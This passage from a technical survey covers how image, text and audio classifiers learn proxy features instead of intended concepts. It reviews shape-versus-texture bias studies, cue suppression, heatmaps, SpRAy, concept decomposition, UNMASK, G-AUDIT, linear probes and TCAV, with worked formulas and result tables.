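| A | 150 | 450 | 400 | 25% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 950 | 80% |

Network B has a much higher shape bias than network A, but it names the right shape in only 4% of the images, compared with 15% for network A. Network B can hardly classify the images. Reporting all three counts next to the ratio would make this clear.

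A second weakness is that a test with conflicting cues measures which cue the network follows, but not whether the network depends on it. Suppose a network gives each class 1 point for a matching shape and 1.2 points for a matching texture. Texture wins on every conflict image, so the shape bias is 0%. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 1 point and every other class gets none, so the network answers correctly.

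A network with a high shape bias can also depend on texture. It might classify objects by outline when the outline is clear and by texture when the object is partly hidden. If all the conflict images have clear outlines, this network will have a shape bias of 100% but still lose accuracy when texture is removed from real photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, base their challenge on this distinction between preference and reliance. They also object to the images that Geirhos and Michaelis used, in which the "texture" often contains colour and pieces of outline. In the aeroplane filled with clock faces, for example, each clock face has a shape of its own. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture. The people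 in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons for each category, which may have biased them towards shape.

All of these faults make the measured difference between people and networks larger, but they don't show how much of it is real. Baker and colleagues avoided one of the faults by using silhouettes in which the misleading texture covered only the object, and VGG-19 still mostly failed to name the shape.

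### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with removal. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph, leave the others as intact as they can, and measure how much accuracy survives:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue suppressed}}{\text{accuracy on the original photographs}}.$$

The researchers suppress shape by cutting the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall arrangement but leaves many parts of the object whole, so they count it as suppressing global shape. A six-by-six grid also cuts through parts such as a head or a wheel, so they count it as suppressing local shape. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is meant to keep edges sharp, and they suppress colour by turning the picture grey.

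The test set had 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The networks classified the same photographs.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
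|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training, the closest match to the networks of 2018, kept about four fifths of its accuracy without texture and just over a quarter without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. They think the texture bias reported in the earlier experiment may have been this dependence on local shape.

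The same table supports part of the older claim, however. When texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depends on texture more than people do. But it also lost more accuracy than people did under every other kind of suppression, so part of the difference may be general fragility.

#### How much of each cue was left

Comparing columns is harder than comparing rows, because the methods don't suppress the cues equally. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 ImageNet photographs, using one index for texture (fine local variation) and another for shape (how well the edges match those of the original). At nearly the same setting as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture index. The six-by-six shuffle left 18% of the shape index. So the 79.5% in the table comes from images that had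 lost about half of their texture, while the 27.6% comes from images that had lost more than four fifths of their shape. This comparison is rough because the two indices have different scales, but it is enough to put the ranking of the two cues in doubt, since a stronger texture filter might have changed it.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression never removes a cue completely and can leave artefacts. Shuffling, for example, creates straight seams between the squares. To test the effect of the seams, they drew them onto unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on photographs with seams alone and 6.9% on shuffled ones. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91.1% and 34.7%. Shuffling therefore lowers the score much more than seams alone do, but the seams account for a large part of the basic ResNet-50's loss. Drawing the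 seams also interrupts a few real edges, so this test slightly overstates the effect of the artefact.

The scoring rule also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the right category received more than half the probability. When they instead took the category with the highest probability as the answer, ConvNeXtV2's figure for local shape rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the 76.3% for people. The basic ResNet-50 rose only from 27.6% to 36.1%. The finding that older networks depend heavily on local shape holds under both rules, but the difference between people and the better recent networks nearly disappears under the second.

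#### Training changes which cue a network uses

The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table have the same design and number of parameters, so the change in training alone raised retained accuracy without local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%. The modern recipe runs longer and alters the training pictures more heavily, for example by erasing random rectangles or pasting in pieces of other pictures. Burgert and colleagues point out that such alterations resemble the shuffling in the test. A network may therefore do better because it was trained on broken-up pictures, even if it still depends just as much on local shape in ordinary ones.

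Lu (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, also changes the training, using a curriculum modelled on how human vision develops. Lu argues that how a model learns matters as well as how much it learns.

It is less clear that a higher shape bias is worth aiming for. Geirhos and Michaelis state in their paper's full title that increasing it improves accuracy and robustness. But Burgert and colleagues cite later studies in which training on restyled pictures may have improved robustness for other reasons, and neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised.

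### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Style transfer works best on pictures of distinct objects. It is hard to say what a tissue sample with the texture of a different tissue would look like, or what the right answer would be. Suppression has no such difficulty, so Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks trained on five everyday, five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

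$$\text{corrected retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A network that has fallen to guessing scores 0 on this scale, whatever the number of classes.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, and removing texture or colour had little effect. The medical networks lost less accuracy from shuffling and, on most of the datasets, a great deal from removing colour. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced the satellite networks' accuracy much more than the others', and they also lost accuracy without colour. When Burgert and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, the satellite networks relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour, but the general pattern stayed the same.

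Whether relying on texture or colour is a fault depends on the intended concept. Farmland seen from above is largely a texture, and the colour of a stained cell can be part of the diagnosis. Even among everyday objects, the networks depended unusually little on local shape for corn, zebras and stone walls, and a zebra's stripes are presumably part of the concept. A developer can use a texture test to identify a proxy only after deciding which cues belong to the concept.

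The everyday result also depends on how difficult the task is. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The 62% is well below the 79.5% that the basic ResNet-50 reached on 16 broad categories, probably because surface detail helps distinguish similar classes such as dog breeds. The networks still depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes.

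### When only the outline is left

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* that seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed a texture such as fur with no outline, and some showed rows of many small objects that kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. dpa-AFX gives no accuracy figures, so its account doesn't show how large the difference was.

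In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks mislabelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes.

The crosses have the same problem as the elephant-skinned cat. They strongly suggest a crossword puzzle, so a wrong answer shows that they outweighed the outline, not that the network couldn't recognize it. The black silhouettes are better evidence because nothing inside them suggests another object. But they are unlike ordinary photographs, which may explain some of the networks' difficulty.

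These results are compatible with those of Burgert and colleagues because the experiments test different things. Suppressing a cue tests whether an observer needs it when everything else is available, while showing only that cue tests whether it is enough. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the three-by-three grid, because they could still recognize an object such as a cat from its parts. The silhouettes show that people can use global shape very well when they have to.

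"Shape" also means different things in the two studies. In a further experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed both texture and colour, and their networks did better with the remaining shape than with texture or colour alone. But those pictures still had edges inside the object, such as the eyes and the line of a leg, which a black silhouette lacks. A network that depends on local shape could therefore do well on those pictures and badly on silhouettes.

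Baker and colleagues had already tested the effects of global shape and local features separately. When they disrupted the global shape of their figures but preserved the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contour locally but kept the global shape, the networks could no longer classify the figures correctly, while people had no difficulty.

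*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, 2025) tests arrangement more cleanly, using pairs of images that contain exactly the same patches, arranged to show two different objects. A network that only registers which patches are present can't tell the two images apart. The test doesn't remove anything from the images or add a conflicting texture. Clues at the seams could in principle reveal the arrangement, but a control network that sees only small regions, including the seams, did no better than chance. Networks with a nearly human shape bias can still be weak at using arrangement, since a few well-placed local edges may be enough to make them choose the shape over the texture.

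The studies agree that many networks depend on local detail more than people do, but they differ on whether to call this detail texture or local shape. For something like overlapping clock faces, the choice is partly a matter of definition. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) still starts from the older premise that networks are more biased towards texture. It adds that many tests have concentrated on the outer contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape.

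### Models trained on images and text

CLIP came closest to people in the suppression experiment. It retained 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 76.3% for people, and was within about three percentage points of them in the other conditions. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning to match pictures with text makes a model rely more on a picture's meaning and less on its surface details. They also cite Gavrikov and colleagues (2025), who found vision-language models closer to people in their use of shape.

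The evidence that text is responsible is weak. CLIP was also trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet without any text, retained 73.0% without local shape. Its 2.8-point difference from CLIP could be due to chance, because the test used 800 photographs.

In the study by Kato, He and colleagues, models trained on both images and text had overall accuracies closer to those of people, but they lost this advantage when an object's whole shape was disrupted or was the only cue. CLIP's high score with the three-by-three shuffle doesn't rule out the same weakness, because the shuffled photographs still contained recognisable parts. To test whether a vision-language model can recognise an object by its outline, a tester has to show it the outline alone.

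## Searching for a proxy that nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far start from a suspected proxy, such as the background or the texture. When nobody suspects a particular proxy, researchers look for one in the model's responses to individual inputs, its errors, its activations or the training data. Most of these searches only return candidates, and a developer still has to test each one.

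### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a baseline image to the real one. LIME instead masks or alters parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

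A gradient describes what a small change would do, which is not the same as what produced the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, rely on, divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards, and each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the units above it:

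$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j* and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit *i* to it. If a unit has a relevance of 9, and two units below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 6 and 3. At the bottom, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies recognised wolves by the snow behind them. This is an easy case for a heatmap, because snow is visible, occupies its own part of the picture, and is obviously not part of a wolf. The example therefore doesn't show that heatmaps are a good way to find unknown proxies in harder cases.

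Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases by planting proxies. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three features to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every picture of a child before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the planted proxy, they added the proxy to pictures that the model had put in other classes and measured

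$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{model answers } j \text{ with the proxy added} \mid \text{it did not answer } j \text{ before}),$$

where *j* is the class that the proxy accompanied in training. They counted a model as relying on the proxy if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three proxies.

They then compared heatmaps in three situations. If the user already suspects the tag and looks at a tagged picture, a good heatmap should highlight only the tag. The heatmaps did this fairly well for the tag and the stripes but less well for the blur. If the user suspects nothing and looks at ordinary pictures, heatmaps can help only if the faulty model's heatmaps differ from a clean model's. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods could not reliably reveal the fault this way. Finally, they showed tagged pictures to a clean model, and some heatmaps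 wrongly suggested that it depended on the tag.

Even a measurable difference between two sets of heatmaps would be little help in practice, because a developer usually has no clean copy of the model to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, some saw scores for named concepts, and a control group saw only the model's answers. The researchers told half of the participants about possible proxies. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been told. Only the concept scores helped those who had, and only when the proxy was visible.

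In 2020, Adebayo and others found that some heatmaps could reveal a proxy, but they already knew what the proxy was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown proxies, and proposes a measure for comparing explanations of different kinds. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains a trace of the proxy, but it can't show that a person would notice the trace, and participants in the study of 200 people did not notice it.

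Part of the difficulty is that a heatmap marks a location. If it highlights a blurred background, the user may conclude that the model relies on the scenery, with no particular reason to consider the blur. Some proxies have no location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations.

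Another approach finds influential training pictures and marks the relevant regions in them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) measure how similarly a training picture and a test picture would change the model's parameters during training, then compute which pixels of the training picture account for that similarity. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps missed. Users still have to recognise from the marked regions that something is wrong, and the study with 200 people gives some reason to doubt that users would.

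### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps automatically. This helps because a single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss and thousands are too many to inspect by hand. The user supplies a trained model and many pictures of one class. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for each picture, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and groups those that look alike. A statistic called the eigengap indicates how clearly the groups separate, so the user can start with classes where the model seems to use several distinct strategies.

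Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy found four groups among the heatmaps for horses. In one group, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it responded to a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

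The researchers then tested whether the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse case mainly shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The aeroplane class is better evidence that it can find an unknown one. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. SpRAy showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by this filling, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing how the software filled the borders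 strongly affected the network's output.

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, which is presumably why one kind of tag produced two groups. A proxy that can appear anywhere in the picture might therefore not form a group. The method also depends on variety within the class. The tag stood out because four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. If every horse picture had had a tag in the same place, the heatmaps might have formed a single group in which nothing stood out.

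In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets in which the proxy almost always accompanied the label, in both the training and validation data. Many methods for correcting a shortcut need to know which pictures contain the proxy. Delzer and Bender ran each of these methods once with the true proxy labels and once with labels from SpRAy's groups. They report that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. They also know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand, so SpRAy's weaknesses also limit the correction methods that need these labels.

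### Grouping a model's errors

A model's errors can point to a proxy without a heatmap. In the invented set of bird photographs, all 50 photographs that the background reader misclassifies have the wrong background, and anyone who looked at them side by side would probably notice.

Error-grouping methods automate this comparison. DOMINO, for example, finds groups of inputs on which a model makes systematic errors and describes each group in words, according to *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026). DOMINO uses a representation that places pictures close to text describing them. Other methods return only numbered groups, which a person has to interpret.

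All of them need errors, and a model that relies on the background makes none when the background perfectly predicts the label. A model that makes some errors may still make too few. A group of errors can also have a cause other than a proxy, such as small or blurred birds. The group only shows where the model fails, so the developer still has to find out which feature is responsible, for example by changing the background while keeping the bird the same.

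### Splitting activations into candidate concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's errors with its activations. The method needs a trained image classifier and pictures with ordinary class labels. It doesn't require labels for backgrounds or any other proxy, and it doesn't change the classifier's parameters.

For each class, the method takes the pictures that the classifier assigned to it, cuts them into patches and records the activations for each patch. It then looks for a small number of directions that can be added together to approximate all of these activations:

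$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one patch, each column of *W* is a candidate concept, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch. Because *U* and *W* cannot contain negative numbers, a concept can only add evidence, not cancel it. In practice, this tends to produce concepts that people can interpret, such as patches of sea or feathers.

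To find out which candidates are proxies, Vitry and colleagues examine misclassified pictures. Suppose the classifier calls a waterbird on land a landbird. The bird still has its bill and its feet, so the evidence missing for "waterbird" is more likely to be the water. When the classifier calls a landbird on water a waterbird, the water probably supplied the evidence. The method therefore uses the gradient to move the activations in the direction that would correct the answer, without changing the model, and records which concepts this step switches on or off. The score for concept *k* of class *y* is

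$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false}}\right).$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed members of the class to which the step adds the concept, minus the share from which it removes it. $E_{\text{false}}$ is the share of pictures wrongly assigned to the class from which the step removes the concept, minus the share to which it adds it. The concept's score is the average of the two. If the step adds "sea" to 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and removes it from 14 of 20 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, with no changes in the other direction, the score is (0.75 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.73. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept that scores above 0.55.

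This reasoning depends on the bird usually being visible. If a waterbird is blurred or hidden, the correcting step may add the bird's missing features, and the method could then flag part of the intended concept as a proxy.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts mostly showed backgrounds. A separate image classifier labelled their typical patches with terms such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour, most of the flagged concepts matched the colours. But the method never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose colour was grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the model treated grey as a default and did not encode it strongly.

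CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, was harder. The known proxy is gender, because few of the blond people are men. The method flagged concepts including hair length, lips and eye make-up, but none correlated strongly with gender. Gender shows in many parts of a face at once, so a method that works on small patches cannot capture it as a single concept.

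Vitry and colleagues checked whether the classifier used the flagged concepts by removing them from the activations and measuring worst-group accuracy again. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The Coloured MNIST row gives the results when the search pictures had the same correlation as the training data.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
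|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

Only Waterbirds gives a clear result. On CelebA, accuracy after random removal varied by ±17.9 points, so the difference between 53.8% and 45.4% is weak evidence that the choice of concepts mattered. On Coloured MNIST, removing the flagged concepts made the model worse, probably because the same directions encoded both colour and shape.

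The method also raised some false alarms. Vitry and colleagues trained a model on digits whose colours were unrelated to the labels, and report that no concept scored above 0.7. But at their usual threshold of 0.55, the method flagged one or two concepts on average. Removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the pictures used for the search.

#### Do the concepts describe what the model computes?

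A list of concepts can look convincing and still describe the model poorly. Researchers usually test such a list by deleting the most important concepts, often by setting them to zero, and they take a large fall in the model's score as a sign that the explanation is faithful. Kumar and Ahuja object to this test in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. It may also produce activations unlike those from any real picture, and a network can behave erratically on such activations.

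Kumar and Ahuja instead ask whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output. They take the amount $p_k$ of each concept in a picture, multiply it by the importance $\alpha_{c,k}$ that the explanation assigns to it for class *c*, and add up the results:

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, p_k.$$

They convert these scores into probabilities and compare them with the model's probabilities for every class. The error is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

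They tested this measure and two older ones on explanations whose quality they knew. For a perfect explanation, built from the model's own final layer, their measure gave an error of 0. The error rose to 0.86 when they replaced the importances with random numbers, and to 0.88 when they made the concepts random too. One older measure's score did not change when the importances were random, and one version of the other gave the completely random explanation a better faithfulness score than the perfect one.

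They then tested seven concept methods on a network that sorts pictures of objects. CRAFT, whose decomposition Vitry and colleagues adopted, agreed with the network's top answer on 90.6% of the pictures, but its error was 0.88, compared with 0.20 for the best method. Agreement on the top answer is weak evidence, since the explanation with random importances agreed on 97.5%.

This does not directly refute the work on Waterbirds. Vitry and colleagues use CRAFT's way of splitting activations but rank the concepts differently, and they don't claim to reproduce every class score. Kumar and Ahuja's measure also applies only to a network's final layer, and they gave each method just five concepts per class. But one of the causes that Kumar and Ahuja identify is relevant, because CRAFT finds its concepts on pictures of one class and may describe pictures of other classes badly. Vitry and colleagues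 likewise take the concepts for "waterbird" from pictures that the classifier labelled as waterbirds, then use them to describe waterbirds that it misclassified. They also remove concepts by setting them to zero, although the comparison with random removal controls for some of the resulting damage.

### Proposing a proxy and then testing it

A search can produce some bad suggestions and still be useful if a separate test rejects them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a search with such a test for text classifiers. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

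A language model reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*". Other steps repair faulty programs and merge duplicates. Because each pattern is a program, the researchers can run it on the whole training set and count how often the pattern occurs with each label.

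The researchers measured the association between a pattern and a label with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In MNLI, the dataset they used, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. They discarded any pattern whose association was not significant in two separate parts of the data, then kept the ten best.

These statistics describe the data, so the next two stages test a particular model. The researchers first select examples in which the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually accompanies, and check whether the model gives that label unusually often. This is a conflict test built from existing data. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language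 model checks the meaning. The result is the average change in the probability of the associated label:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text}).$$

The procedure counts a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained on the task, and six passed for RoBERTa, a later version trained more thoroughly. The ten included negation in the hypothesis and several forms of word overlap between the sentences, which earlier researchers had identified by hand. Three patterns linked to contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data.

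The procedure also correctly rejected candidates in film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. The researchers found ten strongly associated words or patterns in each of two sets of reviews. They had enough examples to test 13 of them, and the procedure rejected all 13.

The edits are a weak point. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. If the other six changed it, a model that responded correctly could lower its probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those six. That would shift the average by about six percentage points, twice the threshold, so an effect just above the threshold could come from bad edits. The procedure also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so Δ*p* can overstate the influence of each one.

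The search can only find patterns that fit into a short program, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find topic, style and other properties that depend on meaning. It can still find patterns that counting words would miss. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identity groups listed in the dataset, but missed *male* and *female*.

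#### Sounds that accompany other sounds

Bolaños and colleagues use language models at a different stage, to describe what a heatmap would only highlight. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound, including applause, dogs and birds. For each kind, they trained one classifier on recordings where a second sound always accompanied it, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without the second sound.

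The method silences short segments of a recording and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and plays it to six audio-language models, which describe what they hear. For each of these models, another language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings and summarises them as five recurring concepts. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six sets of concepts contain it.

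To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, the researchers tested those trained with the accompanying sound on recordings with and without that sound. The table gives recall, averaged over the target sound and everything else.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
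| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall fell by a statistically significant amount for every pair except the dog and the clock, so Bolaños and colleagues count four learned shortcuts. Their method identified three of them by name. For the fourth, it produced only "continuous sound", but a person who then listened to the recordings could work out that the shortcut was wind.

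They also report no false alarms, but their standard was lenient. For a classifier without a learned shortcut, they counted the method as successful if it named the target sound, even if it named other sounds too. For the classifier trained on applause without laughter, it also produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers trace the beep to music cut off abruptly and the explosion to a misheard burst of applause. They treat the crowd noise as another possible shortcut, since 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds. A user who did not know the planted sound would have to investigate all three.

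### Auditing the data before training

Developers can also look for possible proxies before they train a model. Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing) to do this for medical datasets. An attribute is risky if it has both utility, meaning that it helps to predict the label, and detectability, meaning that a model could infer it from the input. A clinic's name may predict cancer very well, but a model given only photographs can use this only if something in the photographs reveals the clinic.

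The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer dataset that combined pictures from a specialist cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler to track tumour growth. The ruler and the picture quality can therefore indicate cancer, but neither would help a patient who took a picture with a phone.

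In one set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes. An image's dimensions can matter because software that fills in its borders leaves a trace of its original shape, as with the aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC, but few people would suspect them. In a set of health records, G-AUDIT rated the doctor's specialty as riskier than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

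A model won't necessarily learn a shortcut that is rated highly. In MNLI, one pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio for contradiction is 10, far higher than for "never" alone, and a program can detect it perfectly, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the test's criterion for relying on it. Similarly, every training recording of a dog also contained a clock, but the classifier did no worse when the clock was absent. The test set had only about 50 recordings of dogs, so the test could have missed a small dependence.

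A low rating does not prove safety either, because the audit can score only attributes that someone has recorded for each example. Hospitals record the year of a scan more often than a blurred background. For attributes that the audit rates as risky, developers can prepare conflict tests, such as pictures of harmless moles with a ruler and of melanomas without one.

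## Reading a concept from a model's activations

A conflict test relies on the model's answers. A tester with access to the model's activations can also look for the intended concept there, usually with a probe. But a probe can learn a proxy too, as researchers have repeatedly found when building probes for truth and lies in language models.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

To build a probe for a concept, a tester collects inputs with and without it, runs them through the network and records the activations *z* of one layer. The network's own parameters stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

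$$p(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + c), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *c* to minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{z \in Z_+} \log p(z) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{z \in Z_-} \log\big(1 - p(z)\big),$$

where $Z_+$ holds the activations for the $N_+$ inputs with the concept and $Z_-$ those for the $N_-$ inputs without it. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the first set and low ones to the second. The tester then measures accuracy on new inputs. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and this direction serves as the concept vector.

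A simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar z_+ - \bar z_-.$$

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites evidence that this difference of means is more robust to noise than a trained probe. But it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented bird photographs, the network computes a bird reading *b* and a background reading *a*, each +1 or −1. The average of *b* differs by 2 between waterbirds and landbirds. The average of *a* is 0.9 for waterbirds and −0.9 for landbirds, a difference of 1.8. The vector for "waterbird" is therefore (2, 1.8), with a background component almost as large as its bird component.

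### Measuring a class's sensitivity to a concept

Because a model may not use what a layer encodes, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure whether a class score responds to a concept vector. For each picture *x* of a class *k*, they compute how the score $h_k$ would change if the layer's activations moved slightly along the vector *v*:

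$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(z(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the score for stripes and zebras is 0.9, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

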